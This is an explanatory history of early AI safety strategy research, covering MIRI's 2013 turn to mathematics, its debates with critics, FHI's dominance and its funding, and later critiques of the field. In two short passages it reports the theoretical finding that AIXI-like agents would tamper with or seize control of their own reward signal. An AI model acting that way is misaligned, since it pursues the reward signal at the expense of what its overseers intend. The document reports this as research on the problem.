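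Katja Grace, working for MIRI, looked for cases in which scientists had tried to prevent a disaster in advance. The physicist Leó Szilárd had foreseen nuclear weapons years before anyone built one, and people often cited him as someone who had successfully acted on such a forecast. Grace wanted to know whether the story was true and what it implied for AI. She interviewed Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, as part of this research.

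MIRI's *New report* (2015) found the story about Szilárd partly true. He correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. It is unclear whether he hoped to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He later persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results. This secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several world powers started weapons programmes in response.

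Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Joliot-Curie's decision is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since secrecy failed as soon as one person with the results disagreed. The comparison with AI is limited because Szilárd knew which measurements would show a government that a bomb was feasible. In 2015 nobody could identify dangerous AI results with similar confidence, so it was much harder to know what to keep secret.

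Grace's other case study, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), examined the 1975 meeting at which biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Grace again asked whether scientists had identified the dangers of a new technology early and reduced them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists interviews with Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the conference's organisers, and the geneticist George Church. The first part of the study covers how closely Asilomar resembled preparations for AI in 2015, including how new the risks were.

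Like the biologists at Asilomar, the scientists who warned about AI were raising the alarm about their own field. The biologists had also shown that researchers can stop work voluntarily, by doing so the year before the conference. But they were deciding about particular experiments that laboratories could already carry out, whereas people worried about superintelligence in 2015 were preparing for machines that nobody knew how to build. Many of the biologists also depended on public grants, so the government could enforce guidelines by withholding money, which it cannot do to a company funded by private investors.

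### Contact with governments, and the 2017 agenda

Szilárd is also famous for helping Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt in 1939. The warning led to a government committee on uranium, but Grace found that the committee does not appear to be why the American bomb project later sped up.

FHI's contacts with governments were at about that stage. Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued in *Managing existential risk from emerging technology*, a chapter in the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, that the most important risks from new technology might still lie ahead, and they mentioned AI alongside bioweapons and geoengineering. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. The 2014 policy brief had suggested that a member country propose UN guidance on transparency about dangerous new technologies, but a briefing informs officials without committing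 them to anything. A case study in the 2021 REF, the official British assessment of university research, cites the openness paper and the criteria paper, so the work later counted as relevant to policy. However, universities write these case studies to demonstrate their influence, so they are not independent evidence of it.

The January 2017 slides for *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* used the term "governance problem" for what Bostrom had called the political problem in 2016. In a talk in Boston in 2017, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He wanted to know what humanity's highest interests were, how AI was likely to affect relations between states, and which strategies were most promising.

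Dafoe's agenda, first drafted in July, turned this into a research programme. Bostrom and colleagues had described what a good outcome would need, such as cooperation between rivals. Dafoe added questions about the people and institutions that would have to bring it about. Political scientists could study, for example, which governments are likely to race or what makes states keep an arms-control agreement, without first settling what superintelligence will be like. By 2023 the literature review *Advanced AI governance* had separate sections on policy priorities, rules for designing institutions and concrete regulations.

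Some of the early proposals are now in use, usually in a weaker form. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would do part of what Yampolskiy wanted review boards to do. But these evaluators depend on the companies' consent and cannot forbid a project. Amodei's legal waiting period, still only a proposal, would give developers some of the time for safety work that Bostrom feared they would lose in a close race.

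Stopping AI development has gained support among the field's organisations, including MIRI, where Sotala worked when he and Yampolskiy wrote the survey that dismissed the idea. They objected that nobody had ever given up such a technology for good. That objection is weaker against a temporary halt like the one Lifland wants, but getting every country to comply would still be difficult.

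## How strategy work differed from technical alignment research

Many of these proposals depended on technical results that nobody had. A review board, for example, cannot approve a safe design until someone knows how to tell it from a dangerous one. The small groups worried about AI therefore had to decide how to divide their effort between strategy and technical alignment research.

In *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, Dewey (2015) divided the field into technical foresight, strategy and system design. Technical foresight means working out, as precisely as possible, what superintelligent machines would be like. For example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in a 2011 paper that agents like AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that tries to maximise its reward, would tamper with the signal that delivers the reward. Strategy asks how society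 can reduce the risk of losing control of superintelligent machines, and includes the 2013 race model. System design aims to build reliable machines or contain unreliable ones. It includes a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling agents", AIs that build successors they can trust.

*The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints Dewey's definition of that problem, which leaves out oppressive governments' use of AI and the difficulty of adjusting to a new economy. Dewey thought those risks were worth studying but fairly separate from the control problem. His "strategy" is therefore narrower than AI strategy as Bostrom or Dafoe understood it.

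### Questions, evidence and tests of success

Technical alignment research focused on the AI itself rather than the people who might build it. For example, researchers at MIRI, which did most of the early technical work, asked how an AI could stay safe while rewriting its own code.

A mathematician can check a proposed way around what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle without having any opinion about when AI will arrive or who will build it. The problem arises for an AI that modifies itself only if it can prove that the new version will still behave as intended. Because the new version will also act on proofs, the AI must establish that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot establish this about itself in general. The AI could therefore fully trust only a successor that used a weaker system, and each generation would be able to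 prove less than the one before.

Strategy researchers had to rely on history, surveys, economic models and argument, which rarely settle anything. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a single "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, such as how fast takeoff will be. Such an update doubles the odds, so someone who gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) would move to about 18% (2 to 9), which would leave many plans unchanged.

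It was also hard to tell whether strategy work had succeeded. MIRI's only quantitative measure was web traffic. Its most visited piece of 2013, a blog post on when AI would arrive, had about 15,500 page views. Muehlhauser otherwise relied on his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed the work closely.

A proof is either right or wrong, but a correct proof may still do nothing to make AI safer. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser said that people who treated its problems as pure mathematics could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing useful. His judgement that MIRI had made about as much public technical progress in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined was subjective.

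The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes a later attempt to compare the two kinds of work. Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism built a mathematical model of how extra money and people contribute to progress on a safety problem. Technical projects fitted the model best because they had clearer feedback. A funder who relied on such a model might neglect strategy just because its effects are hard to measure.

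### Outputs, skills and standing with universities

In 2013 MIRI produced 8 strategic or expository papers, 4 book chapters, 23 analyses on its blog and 16 interviews with experts. Expository work explains ideas that insiders have already worked out. MIRI's public technical work consisted of 5 papers and 7 technical reports, and 35 researchers attended its 5 workshops. Muehlhauser found that interviews were the most efficient way to meet some of his goals for strategy work. Each took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth blog post could take up to 60.

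MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts* describes the people MIRI wanted for each kind of work. An expert on AI's impact should be good at forecasting technology, predicting its effects on society and choosing what to do about them. But forecasters improve through quick feedback, which people predicting events decades away do not get. MIRI suggested that they practise by giving numerical probabilities that somebody could later score, and by splitting long-range questions into parts. It also warned that a person could know every argument in the debate and still predict no better than a layperson.

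Mathematical ability is easier to test, but a Friendly AI expert also had to predict from an AI's equations what it would do in the real world, as Yudkowsky did when he noticed that AIXI would try to control its own reward. MIRI admitted that this skill was difficult to measure, but pointed out that universities and hedge funds find talented mathematicians without a perfect test.

Technical work also had an advantage with universities, because researchers could present many of its problems as ordinary mathematics, computer science or philosophy. MIRI (2013) reported that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had read and commented on one of its draft results within hours of it being posted online. Strategy papers crossed several disciplines, were necessarily speculative and relied on assumptions that other academics might reject.

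This advantage was limited. Of the 35 people at the 2013 workshops, 15 had a PhD and only 3 were assistant professors or higher. Leading researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. Strategy researchers, meanwhile, had a university base at FHI, though an unusual one.

### MIRI's change of focus in 2013

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already handed its courses on rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and sold the Singularity Summit. A one-week workshop in November 2012 had gone surprisingly well. Its four participants assigned probabilities to statements about truth, which partly got around the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for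 its own sentences. MIRI expected further workshops to cost only about $5,000 each.

MIRI planned to spend less than half of its research budget on strategy. It thought that good strategic research would be very valuable, but that very few people could do it, and that newcomers struggled to catch up because much of the existing analysis was unwritten. It also considered itself better placed than others to do technical work. Carl Shulman was still due to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky had spent most of the first three months of that year on the economics of an intelligence explosion.

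MIRI had put most of its effort into outreach since 2006, so when it turned to mathematics, it mainly gave up conferences and community-building rather than strategy work.

### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the new approach with three critics from the effective altruism movement: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysics researcher there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was.

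The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, records five reasons that Muehlhauser gave for favouring technical work:

- MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would.
- Some strategic insights would come only from trying to build a Friendly AI. His example was how many possible AIs would be worse than one that turned everything into paperclips, and how close they were in design to a Friendly AI. If a small mistake could produce one of them, a nearly finished Friendly AI might be more dangerous than an AI with no regard for people at all.
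- Technical problems attracted more brilliant people, whom he hoped to interest in strategy afterwards. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* and had invited workshop participants.
- Academics responded much better to technical research.
- FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work, including strategy.

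There was little evidence yet for the second reason. When a reader asked Muehlhauser in 2013 what strategic information the workshops had produced, he replied that they had produced very little so far. On the third reason, Steinhardt pointed out that different problems need different skills, and he doubted that mathematicians were the best people for this problem. He and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with researchers who actually worked on AI.

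Karnofsky also thought the problem was much too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained to solve. He wanted it to become a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he would like this idea more if he could imagine everyone learning to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned to build a dangerous one five years earlier.

MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, including these:

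| Question | Yudkowsky's view | The critics' view |
|---|---|---|
| Can people leave the hardest safety problems until they have better AI tools? | AI may improve too fast, leaving no time | Karnofsky: better tools will make many of them easier |
| How hard is it to build an AI that just answers questions? | Very hard | Steinhardt and Amodei: relatively plausible |
| Will AI below human level do much to speed up later AI? | A very powerful AI will have helped to improve itself | Steinhardt: it will not have a huge impact |
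| Is it easy to get people to act on safety? | No | Karnofsky and Amodei: relatively easy |
| How much must MIRI do before academics can take up a problem? | Solve 50% to 80% of it | Steinhardt and Amodei: describe it in plain English |

Both sides were wrong about some of this. Companies built question-answering AI far sooner than Yudkowsky expected, although they have since turned much of it into agents. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt pointed out that "neural networks are the hottest thing around". But Steinhardt underestimated how much AI would contribute to AI research before it could do everything people can.

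Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because anyone building a safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky explained that it might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough to give to other people, and because it was a way to start studying how an AI reasons about itself. This is a reasonable way to start a field, but it means MIRI chose the problem partly because people could work on it. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn what people value, but neither of them had an equally precise statement of that problem.

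Most of the disagreement about technical research was over strategy. Yudkowsky wanted safety built in from the start because he expected AI capabilities to jump suddenly, which would make tests on weaker systems a poor guide to a superintelligence. Someone who expected gradual progress had more reason to agree with Karnofsky that researchers should wait until they had AI systems to experiment on.

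### The case for doing strategy first

Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that careful analysis could identify dangers in advance. His example was a 1975 study of reactor safety led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study traced chains of events, such as a broken pipe followed by the failure of a backup system, and estimated how likely each chain was. It anticipated several features of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed.

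Readers replied that he had picked the example in hindsight. A single success is weak evidence unless we know how many similar studies failed. Rasmussen's team also had data on how often pumps and valves break, and nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence.

Technical researchers may work on the wrong problem if nobody has done the strategic analysis. For example, making a neural network transparent would be wasted effort if advanced AI turned out to use a different design. The Future of Life Institute used this example in its interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt, who said that work on distant scenarios might prove "completely confused". The choice of technical problem also depends on timing, since researchers have more time for theory if advanced AI is thirty years away than if it is five.

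Steinhardt and Muehlhauser disagreed about timing in a second conversation, in January 2014, which MIRI (2014) also published. Steinhardt thought estimates of when AI would arrive might affect which field a person entered, but should have little effect on which problem they worked on within it. Researchers could simply find the next fundamental difficulty and try to solve it. Muehlhauser thought timing was "totally relevant", because if AI was more than 150 years away, someone might do more good by working on biosecurity instead.

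Technical work could also be harmful. Yudkowsky estimated that specifying a Friendly AI's values was only about 10% of the work of building it, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to an unusually high standard. Much of that 90% might also help someone build an unsafe AI. In 2013, a critic warned Muehlhauser that MIRI's workshops could attract people who would later lose interest in safety and work on making AI more capable. The critic wanted workshops on strategy instead.

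Muehlhauser replied that new strategic insights had become very hard to produce. Bostrom's book had taken years of work, and Muehlhauser was not sure it would contain anything new to insiders. He thought its main value would be helping other people catch up and contribute, so by his account strategy needed explanation most. MIRI planned to publish short descriptions of research projects that students could take on.

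### Questions that nobody could hand out

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who recruited researchers for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, argued that strategy was still short of such projects. Many talented people wanted to help, but FHI could use few of them. He blamed this partly on a shortage of managers and administrators, but mainly on the questions, which were vague and depended heavily on one another.

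Whether developers should publish their research, for example, depends on how close the race is and how fast takeoff will be, and publishing may itself make the race closer. A new employee assigned only the publishing question can make little progress without taking a position on the others.

Flynn called the work of separating such questions "disentanglement research" and considered Bostrom outstanding at it. Flynn had tried it himself without success. He thought the ability was rare and might have little to do with other talents, and the only good sign of it he knew was having done such research before. This made it difficult to hire for, whereas MIRI could test mathematicians on a precise problem.

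Flynn therefore advised most people to build up their skills or find influential jobs, in government and elsewhere, so that they could act once researchers had worked out what to recommend. He thought it was too early to say whether governments should loosen intellectual property law for machine learning or set up national AI laboratories, because such decisions are hard to reverse. People who knew about China, international relations, forecasting or law were already in demand.

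Flynn later marked the essay as no longer endorsed, and his contrast with technical work had exceptions even at the time. Yudkowsky had also found it extremely hard to turn his concerns into problems that others could solve, and he and Herreshoff had done perhaps half the work on the Löbian obstacle just by stating it clearly. Two months before the essay, Dafoe's agenda had shown that political scientists could study some strategy questions separately.

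### Where the boundary blurred

Researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a piece of work was strategy or technical research. Yudkowsky presented his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion as the first in a series of open problems in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser classed it as strategy. Both labels made sense, because how quickly an AI can improve itself is a technical question, but people wanted the answer mainly to decide how to prepare. An advantage of Dewey's three categories is that one of them, technical foresight, covers this kind of question.

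The two kinds of evidence have since become more alike. In 2013 Grace had to rely on the history of other software, but by 2026 METR could measure self-improvement inside an AI company. METR's study uses technical methods for a strategic purpose. Experiments also make up much more of alignment research than they did when MIRI was mostly proving theorems.

People still use the distinction between strategy and technical research to set priorities. In the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute expected policy and communications to take priority over research, largely reversing its 2013 choice. But its technical governance programme involves both kinds of work. An agreement to halt AI development, which MIRI now wants, would need diplomats to negotiate it and engineers to work out how inspectors could detect a secret training run.

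## How concentrated the money, people and knowledge were

When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, strategy research came to depend even more on one institute in Oxford. In a 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Sebastian Farquhar, who worked at the Global Priorities Project, estimated how AI safety organisations had spent their money since 2014.

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If an organisation worked on AI only part of the time, he counted only part of its budget. He tried to record money in the year an organisation spent it, not the year a funder announced it. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science that might help with safety, such as research on verifying software.

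### Strategy's share of spending

The spreadsheet behind the study lists spending by only two organisations in 2014: FHI, with $0.80m, and MIRI, with $0.95m. It counts all of FHI's spending as strategy and all of MIRI's as technical, so strategy made up 46% of the $1.75m total. In 2015 FHI again spent $0.80m on strategy, and its new centre, SAIRC, spent $0.13m. In 2016 FHI spent $0.70m and SAIRC $0.50m, while eight smaller programmes spent $0.30m between them.

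| Year | All AI safety | Strategy | Strategy's share | FHI and SAIRC's share of strategy | FHI, SAIRC and MIRI's share of all AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0.80m | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.93m | 28% | 100% | 79% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.50m | 23% | 80% | 47% |

Spending on strategy nearly doubled in two years, but spending on AI safety as a whole almost quadrupled and became spread across organisations much more evenly. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each organisation's share of the total and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would be just as concentrated. This number rose from 2 in 2014 to about 7 in 2016 for AI safety as a whole, and from 1 to about 1.5 for strategy.

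These figures are rough, and some conflict. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his spreadsheet implies 61%. Leaving out the small programmes does not explain the difference, since FHI and SAIRC alone grew by 29%. By any of these figures, strategy grew more slowly than the whole field, which doubled that year.

The company figures are mostly guesses. Farquhar estimated how many people at each company worked on safety and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year, including computing. The $1m for DeepMind in 2016 represents three or four people. The spreadsheet lists $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although OpenAI only started that December. Farquhar pointed out that a poorly paid researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. Without the companies, strategy's share still falls, but less steeply,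 from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

Sorting whole organisations into one category or the other causes errors in both directions. MIRI had paid Carl Shulman's salary for years, and he mostly did strategy research. If a fifth of MIRI's 2014 budget had gone on strategy, the total for strategy would have been $0.99m, and FHI's share would have been 81% instead of 100%. The true fraction is hard to determine because MIRI mostly did not separate strategic research from expository writing, even in its own 2013 review. On the other hand, FHI employed people to do technical work, and some of its macrostrategy had nothing to do with AI.

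Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is missing from the spreadsheet, and the Leverhulme Centre appears under ethics, with $0.05m in 2016. The two largest of the small strategy programmes, at Harvard and Michigan, studied incentives within AI systems and threats from AI to the financial system, which are not obviously strategy in FHI's sense. Excluding those two raises the combined share of FHI and SAIRC in 2016 to 88%. The spreadsheet would have to be missing $0.9m of strategy spending, about half of MIRI's budget, for that share to fall to half. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but FHI very likely dominated the subject.

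### A few funders

FHI depended on very few sources of money. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016 about 60% of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The school provided £1.3m between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2m between 2012 and 2014. Amlin paid £0.9m, and a few individuals gave £760,000. Excluding Amlin's money, which was for research on insurance, about three-quarters of the funding came from the Martin School.

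Those amounts already account for the full percentages, so they seem to leave out some research grants, such as the $1.8m that FHI's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first grant round.

That round was the first large funding for AI safety to go mostly to people outside FHI and MIRI. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10m to pass on to researchers, and it planned to award about $6m of this in the first round. More than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100m, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Open Philanthropy helped to evaluate the proposals, decided that there were more good ones than Musk's money would cover, and added $1,186,000, which brought the round to about 7% of what applicants had asked for. Open Philanthropy also valued the round as the first formal request for proposals in the field,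 according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, the page that records this grant.

The grants spread technical research widely, supporting 21 projects in 2016 at universities from Melbourne to Padua. They did much less to spread strategy research, because SAIRC received $0.50m of the $0.78m they provided for it that year. That $0.78m was slightly more than half of all strategy spending in 2016. The field, which had relied on the Martin School, now relied heavily on a single round of grants funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy.

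Short grants made it risky to hire permanent staff. Farquhar warned that the money for FHI and for the Future of Life Institute's grantees would run out in 2018, possibly creating "a funding cliff". Open Philanthropy prevented this at FHI with grants of £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The second grant was about three times the core funding that Sandberg lists for FHI's first eleven years. FHI now had far more money than before, but it came mainly from one foundation.

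MIRI's donors changed at about the same time. The investor Peter Thiel appears to have made his last donations in the field in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and gave MIRI $500,000, equal to 29% of what MIRI spent that year.

### The same people on many papers

There are no good figures for how many people worked on strategy before 2017. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) includes a model that implies about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high. The model assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010, the year the company was founded.

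Even the largest groups were very small. MIRI, the biggest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Among strategy researchers, Dafoe's group at Yale and some of the Future of Life Institute's grantees worked for little or no salary.

With so few people, the same names kept appearing. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* and the 2016 paper on openness alone, and he co-wrote the 2011 expert survey, the larger survey with Müller, the race model, the 2014 policy brief, the paper on the unilateralist's curse and the criteria for good policy. Armstrong and Shulman wrote together about arms races in 2011, then joined Bostrom for the race model. Armstrong also studied past predictions with Sotala. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was running the new Cambridge centre, was one of the seven people who wrote the 2014 brief.

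Funders took advice from the same group of people. When GiveWell reviewed AI risk in 2015, its scientific advisers on the subject were Amodei and Steinhardt, who had both argued with MIRI about its strategy two years earlier. By then Muehlhauser had left MIRI and joined GiveWell as a research analyst. GiveWell linked to his collection of replies to common objections but noted that he had not written it for GiveWell.

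Little work had been published, particularly before 2012. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a LessWrong post from that year, lists five peer-reviewed publications by the Singularity Institute between 2000 and 2011. Yudkowsky wrote four of them and Dewey the fifth. The five appeared in three volumes, one of which was the book Bostrom edited with Ćirković. The post counts eight more for 2012, although publishers later moved some of that year's papers to 2013.

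The institute also compiled a bibliography of AI risk in 2012. It had 89 entries, few enough for a newcomer to read within a year at two a week. In 2013 Bostrom published a chart showing that academics had written far fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. The chart made a fair point about priorities, but it exaggerated the neglect. Counting papers that mention a phrase misses research on nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids that never uses the word "extinction", but it probably misses few papers on dung beetles.

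Publication increased quickly after funding grew. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits its grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and with organising or attending 87 workshops. Most of the projects were technical, so they expanded alignment research more than strategy research.

### Why strategy hired so slowly

Farquhar thought non-technical work had fallen behind because the route into it was harder to specify and improve. Someone who wanted to do technical research could take a computer science degree, then look for a supervisor or a company. AI strategy had no equivalent course, and Farquhar suggested that an existing university create a master's or doctoral programme. He expected the shortage of non-technical work to leave gaps in long-run advice for policymakers and in communication between safety researchers and the rest of the AI field.

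Companies widened the gap between technical safety and strategy research. Farquhar estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent $1.6m on safety in 2016, and the spreadsheet lists all of it as technical. A machine learning researcher who cared about safety could therefore find a well-paid job in industry, while a strategy researcher had to hope for a vacancy at FHI or one of a few much smaller groups.

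FHI received plenty of applications but often thought the candidates were too narrow. Sandberg recalls that many were uninterested in connecting their own research with other people's. In response, FHI started a programme in 2018 to train people itself, giving young researchers two years at the institute. This suggests that suitable people were less rare than its hiring had implied, or at least that some of the necessary skills could be taught. Flynn found that the research questions were also hard to divide among new staff.

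Money was not the only limit on hiring. FHI never spent a large part of its £13.3m grant because the philosophy faculty could process few new appointments and then froze hiring.

### What nobody had written down

Some knowledge was available only to people who knew the right researchers, and budgets and publications do not show how much. Muehlhauser discussed this in a long exchange on LessWrong in 2013 with Wei Dai, the critic of MIRI's workshops and a computer engineer who had written many posts about AI strategy.

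MIRI had given the lack of written analysis as one reason to spend less on strategy. Dai replied that he found it fairly easy to write down his own strategic ideas, and that readers liked them. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Shulman, Bostrom and perhaps a few others had already considered most of Dai's ideas. He said that people in MIRI's strategy meetings were soon discussing arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down.

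Dai asked whether anyone else thought this was crazy. He argued that if the experts could not write down what they knew, either other people would have to work it out again or humanity would face superintelligence with "only two or three people having thought deeply" about what to do. Muehlhauser replied that he already agreed.

He said the delay occurred because there was a great deal to write, other projects often seemed more valuable, and people were sometimes reluctant to publish half-finished reasoning under their own names. Some topics, such as the danger of an almost-Friendly AI, also seemed unwise to discuss in detail in public.

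Muehlhauser had tried many ways to get Yudkowsky's and Shulman's ideas written up faster. He did not think paying them more would make them write faster. He had paid people to interview them and write up the notes, but this mostly worked only when he did it himself, and he was busy running the organisation. A few others, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, could have done it well but were already doing important work.

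Yudkowsky was also writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about scientific thinking, and work on strategy papers took time away from it. The story was apparently MIRI's best means of recruitment. When Muehlhauser asked useful new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, it had become the most common answer.

Dai's strongest argument was that newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, so MIRI would discourage them needlessly by telling them that they first had to match the private knowledge of a few experts. He added that private arguments might not be a good guide for MIRI's own decisions, since no outsider could check them. Another participant agreed that it would help if people rediscovered and published even 5% of what the experts knew. The drawback was that readers might not be able to tell a new idea from one the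 experts had already rejected, unless the experts took the time to respond.

Muehlhauser partly accepted this. He did not want to discourage anyone, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky and Grace had described in detail what data on self-improvement someone could collect next. Grace could also send further notes to anyone who asked. Muehlhauser promised to post some "quick and dirty" thoughts on LessWrong instead of waiting for a polished analysis. But he doubted that many people apart from Dai could reinvent what the experts knew.

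It is hard to judge who was right about the value of this unwritten knowledge, because almost all the evidence for it comes from Muehlhauser, who admired the people concerned. Even if the arguments repeated in private for five years were wrong, the delay in publishing them affected the people who most needed to learn them. Dai and Muehlhauser arranged to continue their disagreement in person, with Yudkowsky, and another reader asked them to publish a summary afterwards.

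*Superintelligence* made much more of the field's thinking available to the public in 2014, but it also made the subject depend heavily on one book. A year later, GiveWell recommended that newcomers read the book, or two blog posts by Tim Urban that largely summarised it, and then an online discussion responding to it. GiveWell knew of no single good source of basic information about recent progress in AI and had relied mainly on conversations with researchers.

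### How much larger the field is now

Strategy and governance work is now much less concentrated. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 500 full-time staff worked on non-technical AI safety in 2025, and 600 on technical research. It lists 45 non-technical organisations. The largest, the European AI Office, has about 10% of the staff, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, has about 8%. By the measure of concentration used above, the list is equivalent to about 25 equal-sized organisations, compared with 1.5 for strategy in 2016. The comparison is loose because the 2025 figures count staff instead of money and include campaigners and regulators. They are also partly guesswork, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

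The field now has the entry route that Farquhar found missing, at least for research. AI safety fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is still small compared with the industry it studies. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her figure is lower than the 2025 estimate, probably because she looked mainly at AI companies.

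Funding has grown even faster than staff, but one funder from 2015 is still very important. Epoch AI's *support us* page lists a $22.7m grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That grant to one research group is about twice what Farquhar estimated the whole field had spent from 2014 to 2016.

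## Whether a small, like-minded field distorted the work

For most of the period before 2017, a few dozen people who mostly knew one another decided which questions about advanced AI were important. Several scholars, some of whom worked in the field, have since argued that this group's shared beliefs skewed its work.

### Transhumanist origins

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide the study of existential risk into three waves. The first began with a 2002 paper by Bostrom and drew on transhumanism and total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, including the well-being of people who do not exist yet. The second wave grew out of effective altruism after 2009. The third, to which Beard and Torres belong, borrows from fields such as disaster studies and pays more attention to what makes societies vulnerable. They do not claim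 that each wave replaced the one before, and many researchers have moved between waves.

They argue that the first wave's values shaped its definitions. Earlier scientists who warned of nuclear war were mainly worried about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk also covers anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could become. He sorted the possible outcomes into four types:

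- a bang, in which a fairly sudden disaster kills everyone;
- a crunch, in which people survive but can never become posthuman, meaning far more capable than humans are now;
- a shriek, in which some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow part of what would be possible and desirable;
- a whimper, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value.

Three of the four refer to posthumanity, which would puzzle anyone who does not care whether posthumans ever exist.

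Beard and Torres think the same values narrowed the choice of risks. If technology is the route to a posthuman future, a few new technologies are both the greatest hope and the greatest danger, and the first wave mostly studied those. It also tended to look for a single cause behind each disaster, which works for an asteroid strike but less well for a collapse with many causes. Because most people do not share the first wave's aims, its researchers found it harder to work with other fields.

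The early researchers describe their motives differently. Sandberg writes that FHI tried to work on what mattered for humanity, whether or not it was fashionable. In 2016 FHI listed three conditions on its website for taking up a question: it had to be critically important and unduly neglected, and FHI needed some idea of how to make progress on it. None of these conditions concerned posthumans. But on the first version of the website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", which is close to what Beard and Torres describe. Such statements can't settle what motivated the researchers, because people do not always know why a question strikes them as important.

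A better reply is that the early researchers' conclusions went against their hopes. The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and became alarmed only after thinking about how to build it. A bias towards a technology would normally lead people to overlook its dangers. The worry is also older than the transhumanist groups. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines improved. Transhumanism helps explain why these people took up the question so early, but it is not a reason to think they got the answer wrong.

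*Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats a harsher version of the criticism, citing an argument by Timnit Gebru and Torres that AI safety descends from a second wave of eugenics through a set of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. The argument has some basis, since Bostrom did favour raising human intelligence through genetic selection. But a reader can reject that proposal and still accept his argument that a superintelligence might be hard to control.

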